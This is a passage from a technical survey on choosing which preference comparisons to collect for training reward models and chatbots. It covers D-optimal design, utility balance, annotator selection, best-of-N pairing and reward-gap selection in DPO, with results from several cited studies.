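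Suppose again that people give clarity and detail a weight of 1 each. The learner can ask about a tie between a clear response and a detailed one, with matrix [1, −1; −1, 1], or about an uneven pair in which one response is better on both features, with matrix [0.105, 0.105; 0.105, 0.105]. If it asks the first question m times and the second n times, the determinant of the summed matrix is 0.42 × m × n. With 200 questions in total, the determinant is largest when the learner asks each question 100 times.

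Scoring the questions one at a time would instead give all 200 questions to the tie, because the total information on the diagonal is 2 for the tie and 0.21 for the uneven pair. The learner would then know the trade-off between clarity and detail very precisely, but wouldn't know whether people care about either.

The split is even, although one question carries about ten times as much information as the other, because the determinant multiplies the information in different directions, so doubling it in one direction counts as much as doubling it in any other. Other criteria divide the questions differently. A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights and would ask about the tie 49 times and the uneven pair 151 times. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in a set of predictions. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality because A-optimality requires inverting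 the matrix and G-optimality requires specifying which predictions matter.

Adding one question changes the determinant in a simple way:

new determinant = old determinant × (1 + p(1 − p) × variance of the gap)

Here the variance is the learner's current uncertainty about the gap. Half the logarithm of the factor in brackets is approximately ½ × Fisher information × variance, which is the formula for the mutual information of a single answer. So if the learner's beliefs are roughly normally distributed, choosing questions one at a time by the determinant is nearly the same as choosing them by expected information gain.

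The difference matters when the learner chooses a batch of questions. Suppose the learner's first estimate of both weights is 1, with independent standard errors of 1. The product of p(1 − p) and the variance is 2 for the tie and 0.21 for the uneven pair. If the candidates include many pairs of each kind, the ten highest scores all belong to ties. But each tie leaves less uncertainty for the next one to resolve, so the best batch of ten contains seven ties and three uneven pairs. The learner can work this out before answers arrive, because the matrix depends only on the questions and the predicted win rates.

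### How similar the options should be

p(1 − p) is largest when both options are equally likely to be chosen, but the information also grows with the square of the feature difference, so the best gap between the options depends on what the developer can change.

If the developer has a fixed set of responses and wants a separate utility for each, there is no feature difference to enlarge. Only p(1 − p) varies from pair to pair, so the closer two responses are in utility, the more precisely a comparison measures the gap between them.

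If the developer can make two responses differ by any amount in clarity, and clarity is worth w per point, a difference of d points produces a gap of wd. The information about w is

d² × p(1 − p) = gap² × p(1 − p) / w²

Setting the derivative to zero gives gap × (2p − 1) = 2, which is where the gap of 2.4 and the win rate of 92% mentioned earlier come from. With w equal to 1, the information is:

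| Gap | Win rate | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 |

The peak is broad, so any gap between about 1.8 and 3.1 gives at least 90% of the maximum, but a gap of 0.2 gives only about 2.3% of it.

This calculation covers a single weight, and the answer changes when there are more. Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derives D-optimal surveys that use one attribute to set the response probabilities. In a consumer survey, this might be the price. Suppose the differences in the other features have a fixed maximum size, while the developer can vary one feature freely to produce any gap. With k weights to learn, the determinant is proportional to gap² × [p(1 − p)]ᵏ, and the best gap satisfies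 gap × (2p − 1) = 2/k:

| Number of weights | Best gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 55% |

A larger gap helps measure only one combination of the weights, while the loss in p(1 − p) affects every combination. With many features, the best questions are therefore near-ties between responses that differ greatly in content. A reward model has thousands of features, so the 92% figure applies only when the developer wants to learn one particular weight.

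Marketing researchers call this principle utility balance. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, showed that rough advance estimates of how much people value product features produce better surveys than the traditional assumption that the features have no value. With these estimates, the designer can offer products that are similarly attractive overall. They report that doing this in five surveys, by swapping and relabelling the levels of product features, reduced the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. The savings were smaller but still substantial when the advance estimates were badly wrong.

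Huber and Zwerina weighed utility balance against three other principles: features should vary independently, each level of a feature should appear equally often, and options in the same question should share as few levels as possible. Without the last principle, a designer could balance a question perfectly by offering the same product twice.

Utility balance has another drawback if the survey adapts to each respondent. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2004) shows that using earlier answers to choose balanced questions biases the estimated values upward, and smaller values proportionally more. It proves this for a simple case with two features. Errors in the early answers influence which questions follow, so they don't simply average out. The bias should matter less for a reward model trained on thousands of answers. Liu and colleagues prove that, under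 their model, maximum-likelihood estimates from D-optimal questions still approach the true weights as answers accumulate, even though earlier answers determine later questions.

### Tests on chatbot responses

Shen and colleagues tested D-optimal selection on prompts from Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless datasets, with responses from the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. Existing reward models simulated the annotators and also supplied the scores treated as true in the evaluation.

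Their reward model was a small neural network that took the language model's representation of each prompt and response as input. The network's score is a weighted sum of the values in its last hidden layer, though not of its inputs, so they treated the hidden-layer values as the features and applied the Fisher information formula to the final weights alone.

In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and considered 20,000 random pairs. It chose between 125 and 1,000 of them to label, then retrained the network on all the labels collected so far. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including these:

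| Rule | What it selects |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | Pairs that contribute most to the determinant |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, counting the information from earlier rounds |
| Entropy | Pairs with a predicted win rate closest to 50% |
| Maximum difference | Pairs with the largest predicted gap |
| Feature determinant | Pairs that differ in varied ways, ignoring p(1 − p) |
| BatchBALD | Batches with high information gain, calculated for the whole network |

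Finding the exact best batch would mean comparing too many combinations, so they calculated the matrix for all 20,000 candidates and chose the pairs whose removal would reduce its determinant fastest. This is quick, but it scores each pair separately against the same total, so two near-duplicates can both score highly. Their method therefore guards less well against repetition than the theory of D-optimal design suggests.

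The two D-optimal rules still produced the best reward models for a given number of labels and gave the most stable results over five runs. Shen and colleagues judged each reward model by how well it ordered 500 responses to each test prompt and by the quality of the response it ranked first. Neither measure shows whether the gaps between scores are the right size.

Entropy selection can waste labels on nearly identical items, and maximum-difference selection can waste them on answers that are easy to predict. In a two-dimensional illustration, entropy selection compared points with similar rewards, while maximum-difference selection compared extreme points with many others. D-optimal selection compared many varied points with a few common ones, which links them all in the comparison graph.

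Smaller batches improved the D-optimal rules because the learner could update its features and predictions more often. The other rules showed no clear trend. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so a developer could do it often.

Comparing responses to different prompts made most methods more efficient, and entropy selection gained the most, possibly because responses to different prompts seldom have the same content, so a predicted tie is less likely to involve near-copies. However, the annotators here were reward models, and people may find such comparisons harder. Shen and colleagues note that these comparisons make sense only if people judge responses to all prompts on a common scale.

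### Choosing lists to rank

The same approach works for rankings. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues consider a developer who has many prompts, each with a fixed list of K responses, and can have annotators rank only some of the lists. For each list, their algorithm, Dope, calculates the feature difference between every pair of responses and adds up the outer products of these differences to get one matrix. It then chooses how often to use each list to maximize the determinant of the matrices' sum, weighted by those frequencies. Annotators rank lists drawn at those frequencies, and a Plackett-Luce model fitted to their rankings gives the feature weights.

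The matrices leave out p(1 − p) because the win rate p depends on the weights the learner is trying to find. When the options have equal value, the sum over all pairs is still exactly proportional to the Fisher information in the ranking, as long as every list has the same length. Mukherjee and colleagues limit the features and weights so that no two options differ in value by more than 2, which keeps p(1 − p) between 0.105 and 0.25. They also tried a more adaptive design on pairs and saw no benefit.

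The design with the largest determinant provably also minimises the total squared uncertainty about the gaps in whichever list is most uncertain. This result extends a theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960. For k features, the best design never needs more than k(k + 1)/2 different lists, however many are available, so 666 lists are enough for 36 features.

The gain over random selection depends on how unevenly the lists cover the features. Suppose only one list in 400 shows how much people value humour, and the rest show how much they value clarity. One question in 400 would be about humour under random selection, compared with half under a D-optimal design. If every list covered both features equally well, a D-optimal design would improve little on random selection.

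In tests with simulated rankings, averaged over 100 runs, Dope needed far fewer questions than the closest competing method to reach the same accuracy:

| Data | Length of lists | Questions with Dope | Questions with the closest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 4 | 60 | 100 |
| Nectar | 5 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 300 | 1,000 |

The last two rows use real prompts and responses, but Mukherjee and colleagues reduced the features to 100 and 36 and simulated the annotators' answers with a Plackett-Luce model that used the same features. The learner's model was therefore exactly right, which it would not be with real annotators.

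Dope starts from existing lists. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) lets the algorithm form any list of K from N responses. The number of possible lists grows quickly, and with 100 responses there are 17 trillion lists of ten.

A standard way to find a D-optimal design is the Frank-Wolfe method, which builds the design one list at a time. At each step, it calculates for each list how fast the logarithm of the determinant would rise if annotators saw that list more often. This rate is the sum of the squared uncertainties about the gaps between all pairs of items in the list. The method finds the list with the highest rate, works out what share of the questions to move to it, updates the matrix and repeats, but checking 17 trillion lists at every step is impossible.

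Their randomised version, DopeWolfe, checks only a random sample of lists at each step, up to 100,000 in the largest experiments. It first calculates and stores the squared uncertainty for each of the 4,950 pairs of responses, so the rate for a list of ten is the sum of 45 stored numbers. After choosing a list, it searches for the best share of questions to give that list by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible shares. It then updates the matrix inverse instead of recalculating it from scratch. The final design gives positive shares to only a few lists, so it needs little memory.

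Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that DopeWolfe approaches the best design, but their bound on the number of steps is very pessimistic because the proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless its random sample includes the best list. For samples of 100,000 from 17 trillion lists, this assumption multiplies the bound by about 170 million. In practice, about 100 steps were usually enough, which took less than three minutes for lists of three from 100 responses.

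The first tests of DopeWolfe used simulated rankings of answers from three question-answering datasets. It ordered the answers more accurately than choosing lists at random or with either of two clustering methods, and it reduced the number of rankings needed on Nectar about tenfold. Longer lists also improved the results.

A second test used the rankings of 100 answers that come with two of the datasets. DopeWolfe beat random selection at every list length. However, each of the annotator's responses came from one fixed ranking, so they never contradicted each other. The test is therefore a poor guide to how DopeWolfe handles near-ties, where most of the difficulty comes from noise.

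### Choosing who answers

A developer can also choose which annotator gets each question. Liu and colleagues give every annotator a reliability for each topic, which multiplies the gap just as attention did in the earlier model. A lawyer might have a high reliability for legal questions and a low one for music. The information about the true gap is therefore

reliability² × p(1 − p)

where p is that annotator's own win rate. At each step, their algorithm picks the combination of comparison and annotator that increases the determinant most.

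They prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. The reason is the same as for the 92% figure, with reliability taking the place of the feature difference: the information is greatest when reliability times gap equals 2.4. Compare an annotator with a reliability of 1 and one with a reliability of 0.5:

| Gap | Information from the more reliable annotator | Information from the less reliable annotator |
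|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.248 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.026 |

At a gap of 4, the more reliable annotator almost always picks the better response, which reveals little about how much better it is. The less reliable one picks the worse response 12% of the time, and a learner that knows this annotator's reliability can use those errors to estimate the gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should not send legal questions only to lawyers. In this example, however, the less reliable annotator is more informative only when the gap is above about 3.3. When responses are similar in quality, the developer should choose the most reliable person available.

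In a simulation with five features, 20 annotators and 1,000 answers, the average error in the weights was 1.25 when the algorithm chose both the comparisons and the annotators, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons, 2.16 when it chose only the annotators and 3.30 when both were random.

The results with real preferences were less clear. Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds scored chatbot responses, and divided the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They trained reward models on 5,000 selected comparisons, used each model to pick the best of two to four responses, and looked up the score that people had given that response:

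| What the algorithm chose | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons only, ignoring p(1 − p) | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Nothing (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both beat every other method by a statistically significant margin. But D-optimal selection of comparisons alone did worse than random selection at both batch sizes, possibly because the batch version takes the 50 or 100 questions with the highest individual scores and so again risks picking near-duplicates. The method also needs enough earlier preference data to estimate each group's reliability on each topic, and a developer has to include the cost of collecting that data.

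### The need for good features and a first estimate

The number of features may be another reason for the weak result on PRISM. The simulation had five, whereas the reward model had 3,072 and learned from 5,000 answers, fewer than two per feature. D-optimal design selects questions to measure the weights of all the features, including any that have nothing to do with what people value. Halving the uncertainty about an irrelevant feature's weight raises the determinant as much as halving it for a relevant feature such as clarity.

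The largest savings in these studies came from much smaller sets of features. Mukherjee and colleagues used at most 100, and the last layer in Shen and colleagues' main experiments had 64. Training also adapts that layer to predict preferences, which should make its features more relevant, but early on it has learned from few labels. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the language model's original representations being informative.

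When there are fewer answers than features, the determinant is always zero. Shen et al. and Liu et al. both suggest adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which is equivalent to starting with a weak belief that the weights are near zero.

D-optimal design also needs a first estimate of the reward to predict p. Suppose the learner aims for a gap of 2.4 but the true weight is twice its estimate. The actual gap is then 4.8, and the answer gives 42% of the information that the best question would. If the true weight is half the estimate, the gap is 1.2 and the answer gives 58%. The learner can reduce such errors by starting with varied questions and updating its estimate as answers arrive. It can also average over a range of plausible weights. In simulations based on a survey about rural landscapes, Ferrini and Scarpa found D-optimal designs promising, especially those that averaged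 over plausible weights using good prior information.

If the options are known to be similar, a first estimate hardly matters, because p(1 − p) is close to 0.25 for every pair. Leaving out p(1 − p) also makes the calculations faster. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) leaves it out for agents that learn from comparisons of trajectories. Such an agent has to produce a trajectory before anyone can judge it, so the algorithm first explores to collect a batch of pairs and then selects the most informative ones. It performed about as well as a version without this selection while using far fewer comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' five-feature simulation, however, leaving out p(1 − p) raised the error from 1.48 to 1.84.

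Other results suggest that neither part of the Fisher information is a good criterion on its own. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tests ways of choosing prompts for comparing two language models. Choosing prompts with the least predictable preferences did consistently worse than choosing at random, and so did choosing prompts with the most dissimilar responses. The first rule resembles maximising p(1 − p) alone, and the second resembles maximising the feature difference alone. However, the goal was to rank the models rather than to train a reward model. Oh and colleagues, who found little benefit from active selection in online DPO, did not test D-optimal design or any other method that seeks varied comparisons.

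A more basic objection is that the determinant may be the wrong criterion. Zhao and Jun object that both D-optimal and G-optimal designs use labels even on pairs where the winner is already clear. They focus instead on unsettled pairs, which suits a developer who needs every pair in the right order, while D-optimal design suits one who also needs accurate estimates of the gaps between items.

Neither criterion directly measures how good the chatbot will be after training. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that most of the optimal designs for collecting preferences are meant for learning the preferences or the reward model. A developer who uses these designs may pay for precise scores on responses that the trained chatbot would almost never produce.

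## Choosing which responses to generate and pair

Most of the methods so far choose among existing responses, but a developer who trains a chatbot on its own output also decides how many responses to generate for each prompt and which two to pair for training. Developers usually generate several and pair the best with one of the others. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes sampling four responses to each prompt, scoring them from 1 to 10 with a judge model and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

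Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns when the best of N responses is paired with a rejected one. The rejected response is either chosen at random from the other N − 1 (best-versus-random) or the worst of the N (best-versus-worst). When N is 2, both are ordinary comparisons. The analysis assumes that whoever picks the best response never makes a mistake, however small the gap between responses.

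### What the reward model learns

Error-free answers reveal only the order of the options, so it isn't obvious what determines the gaps between the learned scores. To find out, Pukdee and colleagues start with a simpler version, in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the chatbot, unrelated to the N candidates. Let P(A) be the probability that the chatbot produces response A, and P_best(A) the probability that A is the best of N draws. The data then contain "A chosen, B rejected" with probability P_best(A) × P(B), and the reverse with probability P_best(B) × P(A). Dividing one by the other gives

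odds that A is the chosen one = [P_best(A) / P(A)] ÷ [P_best(B) / P(B)]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the ratio P_best/P as each response's weight. Training therefore recovers

reward = log(P_best / P) + constant

The same researchers proved more generally in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between their distributions. The model may fit poorly if, for instance, someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

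We can make the formula more concrete with percentiles. Let F be the share of the chatbot's responses that are no better than a given one. A response is the best of N if the other N − 1 draws all fall below it, so when every individual response is rare, P_best/P is about N × F^(N−1), and

gap between A and B ≈ (N − 1) × log(F(A) / F(B))

The learned gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 0.59 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16. If the rejected response is instead the worst of N separate draws, F/(1 − F) replaces F in the formula, and the gaps become 2.2 and 33.

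The learned scores put the responses in the right order, but the gaps between them depend on N and the mix of responses rather than on how much people value the responses. Two responses at these percentiles get the same learned gap whether their true utilities differ by 0.2 or by 4. Raising N from 2 to 16 also multiplies every gap by 15, which under the penalised objective has the same effect as dividing the strength of the penalty by 15.

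In actual best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairs, both responses come from the same N responses, so the better one always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the network widens the gaps between their scores, and no finite scores minimise it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores have a fixed limit, the learned gaps approach those of the independent versions as N grows, and best-versus-worst pairs converge faster.

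The gaps grow with N only because the judge is assumed to make no errors. If an annotator instead follows the Plackett-Luce model, best-versus-random pairs recover the true utilities at every N, because comparing a favourite with the rest gives the correct odds. The Bradley-Terry loss then gets only one comparison's worth of information from each pair, even though the annotator has read N responses.

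### Wider gaps, poorer coverage

A reward model orders two responses correctly if its error in the gap between them is smaller than the gap itself. Wide gaps therefore leave more room for error. Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds for any threshold t:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a target gap of at least t) − error / (t² × coverage)

The error term shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. Coverage, which the paper calls connectivity, measures how well the training pairs distinguish between reward models that would make different predictions on the test pairs. When each response has its own utility and the test covers all pairs evenly, coverage corresponds to the spectral gap of the comparison graph.

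Increasing N widens the gaps but can reduce coverage. Suppose a chatbot gives only four responses, A, B, C and D, in order of quality and all equally likely. Discarding pairs of identical responses leaves these shares of the training data:

| Pair | N = 2 | Best-versus-random, N = 16 | Best-versus-worst, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 16.7% | 33.0% | 0.0015% |
| A and C | 16.7% | 33.0% | 1.0% |
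| A and D | 16.7% | 33.0% | 98.0% |
| B and C | 16.7% | 0.4% | 0.0015% |
| B and D | 16.7% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| C and D | 16.7% | 0.001% | 0.0015% |

When N is 16, the best-versus-random graph is almost a star centred on A, and the best-versus-worst graph is almost a single link between A and D. In the earlier example with ten responses, a star was nearly as good as the full set of pairs because annotators' noisy answers showed how close each response came to the central one. Here A always wins, so its wins provide no information about the order of B, C and D. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 500 compare B, C and D with one another when N is 2, but only about nine do when N is 16.

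Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower limit on coverage that shrinks exponentially with N. In the star, every response is still linked to the best one, so their upper limit includes a term that doesn't shrink, and coverage doesn't have to fall to zero. The single link gives worse coverage. In the example, the share of best-versus-worst comparisons that involve B falls roughly as 0.75 to the power N.

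Near-ties have high Fisher information when the goal is to measure gaps from noisy answers. Pukdee and colleagues assume error-free answers and want only the correct order, so the value of wide gaps in their setting doesn't contradict this. One error-free answer is enough to order a near-tie that would take hundreds of noisy answers. Ordering pairs the reward model has never seen remains difficult, and there a wide gap keeps an estimation error from reversing the order.

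Wide gaps still increase the error term, but the bound includes this effect in a constant. The proof assumes a fixed limit on the size of the scores. Because the target gaps grow with N, this limit has to grow too, and the error term grows exponentially with the limit. The factor exp(B) in the earlier learning-rate bounds arose from the same problem.

Existing datasets also differ in both respects. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback:

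| Training data | Average learned gap | Coverage (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat two datasets with wider gaps, which fits the theory, but this is weak evidence because the four datasets differ in many other ways. A synthetic test in the same paper varied only the distribution of responses. Coverage was low when the rejected responses were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when coverage was low, and could still be poor when coverage was high.

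### How many responses to generate

The bound implies that the best N depends on the number of training pairs. Wide gaps help most when there are few pairs, because estimation errors are large. As the number of pairs grows, even narrow gaps become safe and coverage matters more.

Pukdee and colleagues first tested this on 16 synthetic items whose true reward came from a small neural network, with rejected responses drawn independently. When there were few pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

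They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer prompts from UltraFeedback and judged the responses with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which they treated as error-free. Larger N again helped when pairs were scarce. A reward model trained on 2,048 best-of-16 pairs was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 ordinary pairs, but the best-of-16 pairs required generating twice as many responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). With more pairs, small N matched large N but, unlike before, never surpassed it. The researchers suggest that coverage mattered less because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses. Best-versus-worst pairs did better than best-versus-random pairs when data were scarce, and about equally well when data were plentiful.

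Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of how much work human annotators do. They put the number of comparisons needed to find the best of N responses at log₂(N), but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A knockout among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 best-of-16 pairs would require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed for the ordinary pairs. A large N saves human effort only if people can spot the best option quickly, as they might with images.

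### Which responses to generate

A developer can also widen particular gaps by changing the mix of responses, for instance by sampling from a different model or filtering the output. The gap between two responses grows with the share of the chatbot's responses that fall between them in quality, which Pukdee and colleagues call the between mass. The type of pair determines where that share counts most. These are the learned gaps for each unit of N − 1, using the formulas for independent draws:

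| Percentiles of the two responses | Rejected response random | Rejected response worst of N |
|---|---|---|
| 10th and 20th | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 45th and 55th | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 80th and 90th | 0.12 | 0.81 |

Random rejected responses thus separate bad from very bad much more strongly than good from very good.

To test the idea, Pukdee and colleagues made responses in a chosen band of quality, 30 percentile points wide, more or less common. They then trained reward models on 512 best-versus-random pairs, with N at 4 and ten runs per setting:

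| Task | What raised accuracy | What lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Fewer medium-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| General instructions (UltraFeedback) | Fewer responses in the middle and upper range | More responses in that range |

The safety result is the clearest. Mediocre but harmless responses fall between harmful and acceptable ones, so adding them widens the gap between the two. The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Most generated answers already scored about as high as the correct answers in the test, so the researchers argue that adding more high-scoring answers left too few between the wrong and the right ones. The reward model used as judge also often scored wrong answers above right ones, and the researchers removed test pairs where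 the right answer led by less than 2 points. On general instructions, the best and worst mixes had similar score distributions, which makes the researchers' explanation less convincing for that case.

### Large, small or moderate gaps in DPO

The log-ratio formula also applies to DPO, whose scores are themselves log ratios scaled by β. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the original chatbot, ideal training would produce a chatbot that reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses. If each chosen response is the best of five and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to F⁴⁰, as picking the best of 41 would. The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and cites tests in which best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairs performed about equally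 well.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) uses similar reasoning to derive the ideal distribution of rejected responses for a given target chatbot. It notes that researchers disagree about whether the two responses should differ sharply or only slightly. Experiments have not settled the question.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, favour large gaps because of label noise. Wrong labels shrink the learned weights towards zero, and labels are less likely to be wrong when the gap is large. Selecting such pairs also inflates the weights, which offsets the shrinkage, though nothing ensures that the two cancel exactly. The researchers measured gaps in two ways: with an external reward model, and with the implicit DPO scores of a small chatbot trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset. A negative gap means that the scorer prefers the response labelled as rejected.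 They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs chosen by each rule, and GPT-4 judged how often it beat a reference response:

| Pairs selected | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 47% | 84% | 83% |
| Largest gap, reward model | 66% | 82% | 91% |
| Gap near zero, reward model | 42% | 77% | 73% |
| Most negative gap, reward model | 22% | 70% | 26% |
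| Largest gap, implicit score | 31% | 92% | 90% |
| Gap near zero, implicit score | 43% | 81% | 77% |
| Most negative gap, implicit score | 20% | 32% | 37% |
| Large gap on both measures | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| All pairs | 37% | 92% | 81% |

Near-ties did worse than random pairs in every case, but choosing pairs with a large gap on one measure did not always help. Requiring both scorers to agree worked much more reliably, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from removing wrong labels.

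Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gap. They argue that these pairs produce the largest training steps and have the least predictable answers. But as with uncertainty sampling, unpredictable answers need not be informative, and a wrong label can also produce a large step. Their rule also ranks gaps by signed value, so it first selects the pairs with the most negative gaps, which did worst in Deng and colleagues' tests.

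Even so, these subsets beat random ones of the same size on all four datasets. A check by Qi and colleagues may help explain the conflict. On SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% of pairs scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 68.8% for a random 10%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the low score, since 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs. The most negative pairs may contain many wrong labels, and in the lowest 10%, the harder but correctly labelled pairs just above them may outweigh those errors. The scorers also differed. Qi and colleagues used a chatbot that others had already trained with DPO, and its disagreement with a label may be a weaker sign of error.

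The amount of data probably matters too, because wide gaps help most when there are few pairs. But it cannot explain everything, since both teams tested subsets of about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. At that size, Deng and colleagues also tried pairing responses with similar meanings, which beat random pairs in three of four settings. Their own method did better still in all four.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, resolve part of the dispute by separating two gaps that are easy to confuse. A large gap in a reward model's scores means that one response is much better. A small gap in the implicit scores of the chatbot being trained means that it has not yet learned the difference. The most useful pairs should have both, so they select pairs by

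|gap in the reward model's scores| − |gap in the chatbot's implicit scores|

The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, while the chatbot favoured the right one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With them it scores 0.7, below the average of 1.3. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure produced better chatbots than selecting pairs by either gap alone. This doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues, who favour large implicit gaps, because they also use a separate small chatbot to check the label.

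In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) find that the reward gap between paired responses can also be too large. When they increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to as many as 200, pairing the best with the worst did not steadily improve the chatbot and sometimes made it worse. They then trained four models on each of 21 kinds of pair. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the average reward with a rejected one two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these pairs gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. That was about 3 points above the usual method. Pairs only one standard deviation apart, with both responses above average, gave 34.6%.

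A distance of four standard deviations is moderate only compared with the gap between the best and worst of 200 responses. Best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, and the researchers suspect overfitting. Reducing the comparison graph to a single link might contribute, since training then contrasts only the very best responses with the very worst. Their practical rule is to choose the best of all the responses but reject the worst of just five. If rewards are normally distributed, the rejected response is then about 1.2 standard deviations below the average.

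Results also depend on what a study measures. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on 10% of the data, and for three of the four datasets these were less accurate than models trained on all of it. But chatbots trained on the same subsets beat those trained on the full data in seven of eight comparisons. To be accurate, a reward model must order many kinds of pairs correctly, including ones the chatbot would rarely produce, whereas a chatbot can improve by learning to favour a few good kinds of response.

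Some newer methods keep the near-ties but limit their influence. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example where a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 8% in a near-tie and 50% in a pair with a large gap. Ordinary preference optimisation gives almost twice as much weight to the near-tie, where a mistake barely matters, so the paper weights each pair by its gap. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) instead selects pairs whose training step should increase the user's expected utility. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) first trains on comparisons between the best strategy for a problem and all the alternatives, then on comparisons between better and worse executions of the same strategy, sampling across different gap sizes to preserve subtle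 differences.
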